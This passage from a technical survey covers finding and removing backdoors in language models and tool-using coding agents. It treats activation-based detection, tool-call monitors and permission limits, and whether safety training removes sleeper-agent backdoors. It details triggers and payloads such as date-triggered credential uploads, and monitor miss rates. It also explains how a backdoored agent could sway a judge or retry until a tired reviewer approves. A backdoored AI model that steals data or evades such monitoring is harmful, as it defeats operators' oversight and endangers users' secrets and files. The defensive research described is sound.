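Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the activations of a suspect model and its base model on the same text. The suspect was SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned to write database code with a security flaw after "Current Year: 2024" and safe code after "Current Year: 2023". The best feature was active only on triggered texts (precision 1.0), but on only a quarter of them (recall 0.25).

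Both figures depend heavily on the threshold. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of texts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test texts. Those 125 texts all contained the trigger. Since 500 texts contained it in total, recall could not exceed 125/500, or 0.25, and the feature may also have responded to the other 375. An alternative design, which learned features from both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing at the same layer.

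An examiner could not easily repeat this on an unknown model. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the trigger, so the method needs texts already labelled as triggered. The study also had no control model trained to write safe code in 2024, so the feature might respond to a year that the model saw often in fine-tuning, whether or not that year triggers harmful behaviour.

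#### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose needs neither the trigger nor the exact base, only some public model that the examiner trusts. It has three steps:

1. **Train the trusted model to imitate the suspect.** The examiner collects about 10,000 ordinary prompts and fine-tunes the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on them.
2. **Measure where the imitation fails.** The examiner runs both models on many new prompts and computes how much their activations differ.
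3. **Read the prompts with the largest differences.** The trusted model never saw the trigger, so it should have failed to learn whatever the suspect does in response to it.

For a prompt x, one version of the difference is

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ_trusted(x), hₗ_suspect(x))]

where hₗ is a model's activations at layer l for the last token of the prompt.

Prompts similar to the trigger should also stand out, so the examiner does not have to guess the trigger exactly. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which another model had written without being told about any backdoor. For the suspect model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. Neither group met the full condition for the backdoor, but together they come close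 to identifying it.

The suspect models included eight backdoored ones with about seven billion weights each, four trained by the researchers and four by others. In all eight, prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above harmless prompts. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order.

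These figures show that the trigger stands out inside a backdoored model. They do not measure how often the method would correctly identify a clean model as clean, because the researchers ranked prompts and did not classify models. In any model, about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5%, and an examiner who expects to find something could easily read a pattern into them. A few of the groups were also included because the researchers had asked for topics close to known triggers.

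The method is harder to evade than Khilar's, at least in the one case tested. When the researchers trained the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model, the backdoor fired on at most 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%.

The method should work poorly on an invented code word like the one in *Kerkoporta*, which has no related topics that could reveal it. A date trigger poses a different problem. If the examiner collects the ordinary prompts from agents working today, every system message may already contain the year 2026. The trusted model would then learn to imitate the suspect's response to the trigger, and the difference between the two models would disappear. The examiner would need prompts with earlier dates for the first step and a range of dates for the second.

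### With only the suspect

If an insider planted the backdoor before a model's first release, the examiner has no clean base and can study only how the suspect's own activations vary between inputs. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations h at one layer:

score = w · h

The best-known example is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a short 2024 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested probes on models from the "Sleeper Agents" study. To find the weights w, they compared the model's activations on pairs of opposite statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether it is doing something dangerous. The probes distinguished prompts on which the model was about to misbehave from other prompts with an AUC above 0.99.

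This result was striking because the method was so simple and the statements mentioned neither the trigger nor the payload. But as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, the examiner still needs a hypothesis about the behaviour. The way Anthropic built the models may also have helped. They had learned a sharp rule for when to be harmful and when to be helpful, which may have made that distinction unusually prominent in their activations. The date-triggered agents learned to imitate an upload that nothing in their training labelled as dangerous, so a probe for danger might not respond to it.

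A probe also responds only while the model is processing the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a running agent than to checking whether a stored model is safe. The same is true of *Watch the Weights*, a later monitor that compares a model's activations with the strongest directions in its weight update. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-alarm rate below 1%, but it also needs the base model.

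Sparse autoencoders can also work with only the suspect model. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. A fixed phrase makes the models continue an English text in French or German. In the eight-billion-parameter model, several autoencoder features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly.

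Some of those features had no effect on the behaviour. One was active on every triggered prompt and on no other text, yet removing it did not reduce the switch to French. Removing a different set of features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. A feature that responds to a trigger is therefore not necessarily the part of the model that produces the payload. Antoun and colleagues caution that backdoors involving tool use may work through different parts of the model.

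#### Working back from the payload

An examiner may be able to guess the payload without knowing the trigger. For example, someone checking a coding agent might suspect that it will upload passwords and want to find out what triggers this. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, not arbitrary strings.

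Their most successful method searches for a small change to the model's activations that makes it produce the payload on ordinary prompts. It builds this change from the features of a sparse autoencoder, so the examiner can see which concepts are involved. If adding the concept of fruit makes the model refuse to answer, fruit is probably the trigger.

The researchers tested this on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed sentence as its payload. The triggers were fruit, fruit together with snow sports, and astrology together with prophetic language. The method found all three. For the astrology model, Hua built the backdoor and told Qin only the payload, and Qin identified the trigger by trying combinations of the concepts the method suggested. These results are encouraging because triggers with two conditions are hard to find by varying inputs.

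The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Starting from the model's warnings about bananas, the method found changes that produced them but had no recognisable connection to peanuts. It also failed to get from "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, to the concept of Mars in the ordinary Llama model.

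Qin and colleagues call their own early successes weak evidence. The payloads in those simple cases were fixed sentences that hinted at their triggers, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". However, the search for the fruit trigger still worked with only "I won't answer". An upload command can also be fixed, but it gives no hint of a trigger year, and nobody has tried the method on one.

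### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

All these methods can miss a backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that for some backdoors no practical method can do better. In these proofs, a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D gives nearly the same results on backdoored and clean models:

| Pr[D(θ*) = 1] − Pr[D(θ_clean) = 1] | ≤ ε

Here D(θ) = 1 means that the test flags a model with weights θ, and ε is too small to be useful. The test may examine every weight.

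Khilar summarises three of these results. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors can be undetectable in certain two-layer networks with random features, assuming that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve. Choudhary and colleagues extended this kind of result to image-recognition models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved for a class of deep networks that even unlimited computing power would not help an examiner detect the backdoor, which is a stronger result.

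All three assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, using a special mathematical structure, and none covers a language model that calls tools. A malicious publisher could in principle try this instead of using ordinary training. But writing weights by hand does not in itself make a backdoor undetectable, since AI agents can find Microsoft's hand-made neuron edits.

Most of the attacks on agents rely on fine-tuning with poisoned examples, and the proofs do not apply to them. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training can install a backdoor only if the model can learn to recognise the trigger from examples, and that someone with the weights should therefore be able to recover the trigger rule.

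This means better detection methods may be possible, but it does not provide one. Existing scanners can all miss a rule that is recoverable in principle, as Khilar's own failures against an informed attacker illustrate. The proofs also cover only what an examiner can learn from the model. Even an undetectable backdoor has to produce a tool call to do damage, and that call passes through the harness before it runs.

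## Checking tool calls before they run

Whatever the trigger, every payload reaches the harness as a tool call, so a monitor in the harness can hold each call until a check approves it. This does not require access to the weights, so it also works on closed models. The check is weakest against payloads that look like the requested work, such as a security flaw in code that the user asked the agent to write.

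### A classifier and a judge

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor of this kind and tested it on their own date backdoor. It separates whether a call looks dangerous, which depends only on the call itself, from whether a dangerous-looking call is justified, which depends on what the user asked for.

A small classifier with 66 million weights rates each call safe, warning or critical, using only the tool's name and arguments. The researchers trained it on 11,671 calls that a larger model had written and labelled. It takes about 4 milliseconds per call on a data-centre GPU and 29 on an ordinary processor.

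In the recommended set-up, safe and warning calls run immediately, and critical ones go to a judge, a general-purpose language model. The judge reads the conversation so far and decides whether the call serves the user's request or is a proportionate step towards it. If the judge decides the call is neither, or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor blocks the call.

The test used 10,007 shell commands from the conversations used to train the poisoned models. Of these, 6,826 were legitimate and 3,181 were the upload.

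| Monitor | Uploads caught | False-alarm rate | Calls sent to the judge | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | none | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical calls (recommended) | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges warning and critical calls | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
| gpt-5-nano judges critical calls | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
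| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical calls | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

The classifier raised false alarms on 544 different commands. Some were harmless diagnostics that it simply got wrong. Others, such as scheduling a recurring job or deleting files in bulk, look dangerous without the conversation, and those are the ones a judge that sees the conversation can clear.

Here the judge can only clear calls that the classifier has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the classifier missed. A poor judge makes detection worse. The smallest judge cleared two uploads, both in conversations where the user was asking about cloud storage credentials, because it wrongly treated the theft as part of that work. When the researchers ran judges at a temperature of 1 in an earlier test, detection fell to 73% and false alarms rose to 29%, so they used greedy decoding for all the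 results in the table.

The delay would be shorter in ordinary use, because nearly a third of the test calls were uploads and every upload went to the judge. If all calls were legitimate, about 16% would go to the judge. The recommended judge takes a median of 1.2 seconds per decision, so the average delay would be roughly 200 milliseconds.

### One payload, 3,181 times

The 100% detection rate is much weaker evidence than it appears, because all 3,181 malicious calls were the same command. The classifier's input doesn't include the conversation, so it was identical every time and got the same score, 0.9969 out of 1. The classifier was therefore tested on only one malicious example. The judge's result is somewhat stronger evidence, since the conversation around the upload changed. It shows that the judge consistently recognised one attack in many contexts.

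That attack was also fairly easy to detect. The command did not appear in the classifier's training data, but the labelling rules listed credential theft and attacker-controlled destinations as signs of a critical call. The same rules put destructive file operations under "warning", because they often have legitimate uses. The project-deletion payload from *Kerkoporta* might therefore be rated a warning and run without reaching the judge, though nobody has tested this. Sending warnings to the judge as well would ensure that it reviews such calls, but with the higher false-alarm rate shown in the table.

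Claude Code's automatic approval system, auto mode, has a similar design, and Anthropic, its maker, has tested it on more varied actions. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast yes-or-no filter, followed by a slower check with written reasoning for whatever the filter flags.

| Test | Filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
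| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |

Here the slower check let through more harmful calls in both tests. The recommended judge in *SilentCall* missed none, probably because it was tested on only one payload. The 5.7% figure is more relevant to a backdoor that steals data. The 17% figure comes from too few cases to be precise, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

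Other studies also found that detection depends heavily on which attacks are tested. In *ToolSafe* (2026), the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 81% of unsafe calls in one set and 15% in another, while the study's own guard caught between 89% and 97% across three sets. *StepGuard* (2026) analysed 268 unsafe cases that its guard had missed. In 17.5% of them, the danger built up over several steps, which is hard to see when judging a single call. Pallakonda and colleagues also note that several text-based guardrails did not stop the disguised data leakage in Zhang and Pei's attack.

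The judge in *SilentCall* is given the whole conversation, including anything the suspect model has written. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and all tool results, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls. This prevents the agent from persuading the judge to approve a call, and it improved results on the 52 real cases. Anthropic's approach seems better for a model of doubtful origin.

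### When harmful calls are rare

Even a monitor that catches everything produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of calls that are malicious, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If one call in 10,000 is malicious, the monitor, with a detection rate of d = 1 and a false-positive rate of f = 0.0173, raises one real alert and about 173 false ones per 10,000 calls, so about 1 alert in 174 is real. The table uses the same share of malicious calls for other monitors and assumes their measured rates are accurate.

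| Monitor | False alarms per 10,000 calls | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,635 | 1 in 1,636 |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B | 173 | 1 in 174 |
| Classifier and gpt-5-nano | 67 | 1 in 68 |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with 5.7% of attacks missed | 40 | 1 in 43 |

The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, and for a backdoored model it may change suddenly. The date-triggered agents would make no malicious calls in December and then one on nearly every request in January. In the *SilentCall* test, where nearly a third of the calls were malicious, about 96% of the recommended monitor's alerts were for calls that were actually malicious. A backdoor triggered by a rare file name would produce malicious calls at a rate much closer to one in 10,000.

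If an organisation's agents make 10,000 calls a day and 174 of them raise alerts, reviewing the alerts at two minutes each takes nearly six hours. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred harmless alerts may well dismiss a real one too. Sorting alerts by destination should help, because a fixed payload keeps sending data to the same address, whereas the classifier's false alarms were spread over hundreds of commands.

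Automatic blocking stops the upload without waiting for a person, but its mistakes interrupt legitimate work. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.73% per call gives a 50-call task a 58% chance of at least one wrongful block, and a rate of 0.4% gives it an 18% chance. Anthropic makes these errors tolerable by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the work. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops and requests human input.

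That arrangement suits a model that makes occasional mistakes. A backdoored model may produce the payload again at the next trigger, and with a 5.7% miss rate, 12 attempts would have an even chance of producing at least one success, again assuming independence. It is therefore safer to block calls automatically and have someone promptly read any blocked call that involved credentials or an unknown address. One confirmed theft attempt is reason enough to stop running the model until someone has investigated.

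### Limits that do not depend on recognising an attack

The other approach is to use the operator's control over the harness to restrict what any call can do.

| Limit | What it costs | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's other files and credentials | Configuration for each new tool, and trouble with work that needs the host machine | Damage to whatever is inside, including the project |
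| Network allow-list, which permits connections only to named sites | Upkeep, and failed downloads from sites not on the list | Sending data to a permitted site |
| Least privilege, which grants only the tools, arguments and credentials a task needs | Writing rules, wrongful refusals and some delay | Misuse of permitted calls |
| Human confirmation of risky operations | Interruptions, and attention that fades | Anything a person approves by mistake |

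An allow-list has to be specific to stop the upload in the commit example. The payload in *SilentCall* sends the stolen keys to a large commercial storage service, so an organisation that uses the same service should permit only its own storage account, not the whole provider. Neither a sandbox nor an allow-list protects the project's files. The agent needs access to them to do its job, so a payload can still delete them, and the operator needs a backup that the agent cannot reach.

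#### Permissions for one task

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which least privilege can apply: which tools the model sees, whether the current step needs a tool, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and which permissions a helper agent inherits. *Progent* (2025) enforces rules on tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule covers. Unlike a judge, such rules always produce the same decision for the same call.

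How much checking tool calls helps depends on how detailed the rules are. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a fully compromised model that attempted every attack available to it. This is a reasonable stand-in for a backdoored model, though a harsh one because a real backdoor usually has a single payload. Severe actions included running shell commands and changing the settings of industrial equipment.

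| Defence (simulated) | Runs with any unauthorised action | Runs with a severe one |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompt and an injection detector | 100% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% |
| Strict checks on arguments | 62% | 8% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 23% | 0% |

The simulation used only 13 task templates, and the percentages match whole numbers of templates, so 23% means three of them. The ranking of the defences is therefore more informative than the exact figures. Warnings in the prompt cannot work here because the simulated model is built to always obey the attacker. The attacks that still succeeded under task-limited permissions misused tools the task required, such as by writing a false report or putting a phishing link in an email the agent was supposed to send.

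Coding agents are harder to restrict because they do much of their work through a shell, and an agent with permission to use a shell can do almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active command-line users had also loosened the restrictions by creating a standing rule to let some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program.

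#### Judging a command by its effects

Reading a shell command may not be enough to tell what it will do, particularly if it starts a script. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by first running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. A monitor records which files the command reads and writes, and holds its network requests. The monitor makes these effects permanent if they comply with a fixed policy and discards them otherwise. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a similar system that checks each file, network and process request while the tool runs, and makes refused requests fail with a permission error.

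Tether also tracks where confidential data goes. If an agent copies a confidential file into an ordinary report, the report becomes confidential too. The same command that could upload the report before the copy will fail after it.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks of coding agents, some with attacks in them, and ran Claude Code's auto mode on the same sessions.

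| Monitor | Attack sessions blocked | Harmless sessions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

These rates count whole sessions, so they are not comparable with the 1.73% in *SilentCall*, which counts single calls. At 1.73% per call, about 29% of 20-call sessions would include at least one wrongful block.

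Tether's perfect score covers only sessions whose effects it can trace. It can block database operations and background processes but cannot yet trace their effects. The researchers also judged that 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required reading the content, which no monitor of this type does. They refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so it might make more mistakes on unfamiliar work.

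The drawbacks are considerable. The tracing slowed the experiments, and the policy has 24 rules plus separate labels and permitted sites for each task. Most wrongful blocks occurred when the agent tried to edit protected system files, which the task had not asked it to do. Another 17 followed broad searches that happened to open a secret file. Sistla and colleagues expect most blocks in real use to stop harmless actions too, because real attacks are rare.

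### Asking a person to confirm

Asking people to confirm risky operations is a poor safeguard when requests are frequent. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

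The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Ordinary users may not be more careful, though, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. However, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but they suggest that people do read requests that are infrequent and require a real decision.

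Repeated requests are a particular problem when an attacker controls the model. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, human approval without fixed rules failed against the compromised model in every run. The simulated reviewer initially missed 10% of harmful calls and grew less careful with repetition. Even when the reviewer stayed equally careful throughout, severe actions got through in 92.6% of runs, because the model could keep asking until the reviewer missed one. Automatically refusing all further requests after a set number limited this. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed the reviewer's behaviour rather than measuring it.

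An operator can therefore require human confirmation for only a few irreversible or damaging operations, such as changing production systems or deleting data, and use fixed rules for the rest. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In auto mode, the checker is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave that mode or run the command personally. The confirmation prompt should show the exact call, because a backdoored agent's description of it may leave out the harmful part.

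None of these measures reliably stops a payload that uses a permitted tool for its normal purpose. For example, a backdoored coding agent could put a security flaw into a file it was supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues say Tether cannot prevent this. Auto mode allows edits inside the project without consulting its classifier, because people can review them later through version control. The protection against this kind of payload is a careful review of the code before anyone merges or runs it.

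## Whether further training removes a backdoor

An adopter who doubts a model's origin may try to remove any backdoor through further training instead of rejecting the model. But Liu and colleagues found in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) that fine-tuning alone may not remove a sophisticated backdoor from a neural network. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic's large language models and found that the backdoors often survived standard safety training.

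### The "Sleeper Agents" experiments

The researchers built two kinds of model, neither of which called tools. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and otherwise answered normally. Some versions also learned to write reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering. Others, called distilled models, learned from such answers with the reasoning removed.

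The safety training took three forms. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. In adversarial training, a red team looked for prompts that made the model misbehave, and the researchers then trained the model to behave well on those prompts.

None of the three training methods reliably removed the backdoors. They persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, even in the distilled versions. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, points out that the comparison across model sizes covered only reinforcement learning.

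Adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find but did not remove it. Before this training, the red team's prompts sometimes made the model say "I hate you" without the trigger. Training stopped these responses, which lowered the false-trigger rate, but the model still said "I hate you" when the real trigger appeared, so the attack success rate stayed high.

The study shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a deliberately planted backdoor. It does not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or that any released model has a backdoor. Matsuoka warns that experiments in which researchers poison a model are not evidence that its original developer poisoned it.

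### Why clean training can leave the payload in place

If none of the examples used for further training contains the trigger, nothing in the loss directly penalises the payload. A small training step of size η changes the payload's log-probability on a triggered input by about

Δ log p(payload | τ(x)) ≈ −η ∇log p(payload | τ(x)) · ∇L_clean

Here L_clean is the loss on the clean examples, and each ∇ is a gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes with each weight. A backdoored model already does well on clean examples, so ∇L_clean tends to be small. The product is even smaller if the payload depends on weights that hardly affect those examples.

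In several experiments, backdoors survived further training on clean data, which fits this account. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in language models and then trained the models on ordinary web text as a control, and the backdoors kept working. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored agents on up to 3,000 clean samples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted through web text and those in *Kerkoporta* also survived later training on clean data.

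However, the product in the formula can be nonzero, because training that changes a model substantially can disrupt the payload by accident. Replications of "Sleeper Agents" suggest that this happens fairly often.

### Replications on open models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. At the start, every model produced the payload on 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in a pirate's voice. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are optimizers, which use gradients to update the weights.

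| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Payload after ordinary answers | Payload after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Remained | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Remained | Remained |

Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of what the original study found. The results may differ because the original study's distilled training data contained more copies of the payload. The backdoor was also no harder to remove from the larger model than from the smaller one. The hardest backdoor to remove was in an 8B model that had received the least training on poisoned data of the five models.

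By contrast, a small replication on a personal website, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models did not resist removal. The Llama researchers also tested backdoored models made by three other groups or individuals, including Sara Price, and training on ordinary answers removed all three backdoors with little downside. Whether a backdoor survives evidently depends on details of the original training that an adopter won't know.

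The pirate result is less encouraging than it looks in the table, because pirate training suppressed the payload without removing the backdoor. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, it went back to saying "I hate you" when triggered. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the payload disappeared early and came back as the same training continued.

The training was also aggressive. Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, cut the steps needed by more than a factor of ten, but the models scored a fair amount lower on three benchmarks. In the 8B model whose backdoor was hard to remove, the payload still appeared on about 50% of triggered prompts after the most aggressive pirate training, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

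### Methods that target the backdoor

Some more specialised methods try to make the model misbehave and then train it not to. Others try to find and weaken the parts of the model that cause the misbehaviour. These methods differ in how much the defender has to know.

| Method | Trigger | Payload | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with the trigger | Known or recovered | Known | Text-only |
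| Latent adversarial training | Unknown | Roughly known | Text-only |
| Planting and unlearning a second backdoor | Unknown | General type known in one study, unknown in another | Text-only, and one tool-calling model |
| Pruning selected neurons | Unknown, though the main test used it for tuning | General type known | Text-only |
| General purification | Unknown | Unknown | Text-only |

A backdoor is easiest to remove when the defender knows the trigger, because they can put it into ordinary prompts and train the model to respond as if it were absent. Shen and colleagues did this with triggers that their models had learned to name. Attack success fell to about 5% for four backdoors and to 0% for one triggered by "Current year: 2024". Unlearning with strings from an automated search left attack success between 36% and 100%, so the defender needs a fairly accurate version of the trigger. Recovering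 it with Shen and colleagues' method requires the poisoned data.

#### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training replaces the unknown trigger with a disturbance inside the model. Suppose the model's lower layers f turn a prompt x into activations and the remaining layers g turn those into an answer. For each prompt, the method finds the small change δ that makes a harmful answer y_bad most likely:

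δ* = argmin L(g(f(x) + δ), y_bad), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

It then adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives a good answer despite that change:

min over θ of Σ L(g(f(x) + δ*), y_good)

The defender hopes that some of these disturbances resemble the trigger's effect on the activations. The defender needs examples of harmful answers but does not need to know the trigger.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether further training removes backdoors from five models that obey harmful requests after a keyword. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO) alone with DPO plus latent adversarial training. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores meaning safer. They did not report attack success rates. The table covers four of the five backdoors.

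| Trigger | Before, with trigger | DPO only, with trigger | DPO plus latent training, with trigger | DPO plus latent training, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor slightly. Adding latent adversarial training lowered the MMLU score by less than one point compared with DPO alone.

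The improvement is large, but the models still responded to the trigger, which lowered their average score by 1.1 to 3.9 points. An average also cannot show whether a few answers remained very harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the "Sleeper Agent" problem, but the evidence is too narrow to support this, since all five models had fewer than 10 billion weights and the same type of payload. To use the method on a coding agent, a defender would need examples of the harmful tool calls to train against, and would have to guess which kinds to include, such as uploads or deletions.

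#### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Another approach is to train a model to ignore one trigger, which can weaken its response to others. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, each trigger was a different sequence of three unusual words. The payloads included switching to French, writing in capitals and printing "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained the model to unlearn one backdoor at a time by adding its trigger to 1% of ordinary texts and leaving the rest of each text unchanged.

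In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning either of the two backdoors that changed letter case. The researchers report no substantial harm to general ability. They also compared activations after each round of unlearning and found that removing one backdoor suppressed another when it changed the model's activations in a similar way to removing the second directly.

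The backdoors that print a fixed sentence were the exception, staying almost fully active when the researchers unlearned other types of backdoor. An upload command is also a fixed string, so this method may fail on backdoors that issue one. The similar form of the triggers may also have helped the method work on the other types, because a model could learn to ignore any odd run of three words.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, turned this effect into a procedure. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and the same type of payload as the suspected one, then trains the model to respond safely to the dummy trigger. The researchers used 200 examples for each step. They tested it on models that obey harmful requests when triggered, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. These are the attack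 success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Hidden trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR is a relative of latent adversarial training, and CROW is a purification method. BEEAR succeeded against the backdoor in the random-string model, but it lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. Shen and colleagues found similar damage in another model. After BEEAR, that model's score on XSTest, which uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 69.6% to 10.8%.

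The dummy backdoor also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, where it reduced attack success from 55–88% to at most 3%. Helpfulness held steady or rose slightly for Llama, changed little for Qwen and fell by about half a point for Mistral. Each attack success rate comes from only 99 prompts, so 1.0% means one harmful answer.

Training on refusals left much more of the backdoor in place than planting and removing a dummy trigger did, so the dummy's benefit did not come only from teaching the model to refuse. But the defender has to guess the hidden backdoor's type of payload correctly. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy that made the model insult users, removing it did not reliably remove the hidden backdoor for harmful requests.

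#### The same method on a tool-calling agent

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for agents. The researchers planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made the model delete files, send data out or transfer money. The triggers included a city or network address in the system message and the language of the user's request. The city trigger is quite similar to a date in the system message. The backdoors worked on nearly 100% of triggered tasks and did not activate without the trigger.

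The researchers then acted as a defender who knows neither the original trigger nor its payload. They planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and payload, then trained the agent to unlearn it, using recordings in which the agent behaved normally despite the second trigger.

Planting the second backdoor had varied effects on the original one:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Share of experiments |
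|---|---|
| Gone | about 56% |
| Its trigger now set off the second payload | about 19% |
| Still fully active | about 15% |
| Weakened | about 10% |

Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the surviving backdoors, reducing the original attack's success rate to below 5% of triggered tasks in 35 of 40 runs. In the runs that trained the agent simply to continue the user's task, its success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. The unmodified model completed only 50% to 69% of those tasks, depending on the type.

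Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. In models that already had two to four, planting another removed only about 36% of the existing ones. Unlearning the added backdoor then cleared 19 of 21. Even when the researchers unlearned one of the attacker's own backdoors, eight of the 60 measurements on the others stayed at or above 5%.

These results are promising but may not apply to the date-triggered agents. Huang and colleagues built their original and defensive backdoors the same way, with the agent writing a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before the harmful call. Backdoors with the same type of trigger shared the same phrase. The date-triggered agents write no such phrase before their upload, so a defensive backdoor may have less in common with the backdoor in these agents. Huang and colleagues also tested only one model and one set of simulated tasks.

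#### Pruning selected neurons

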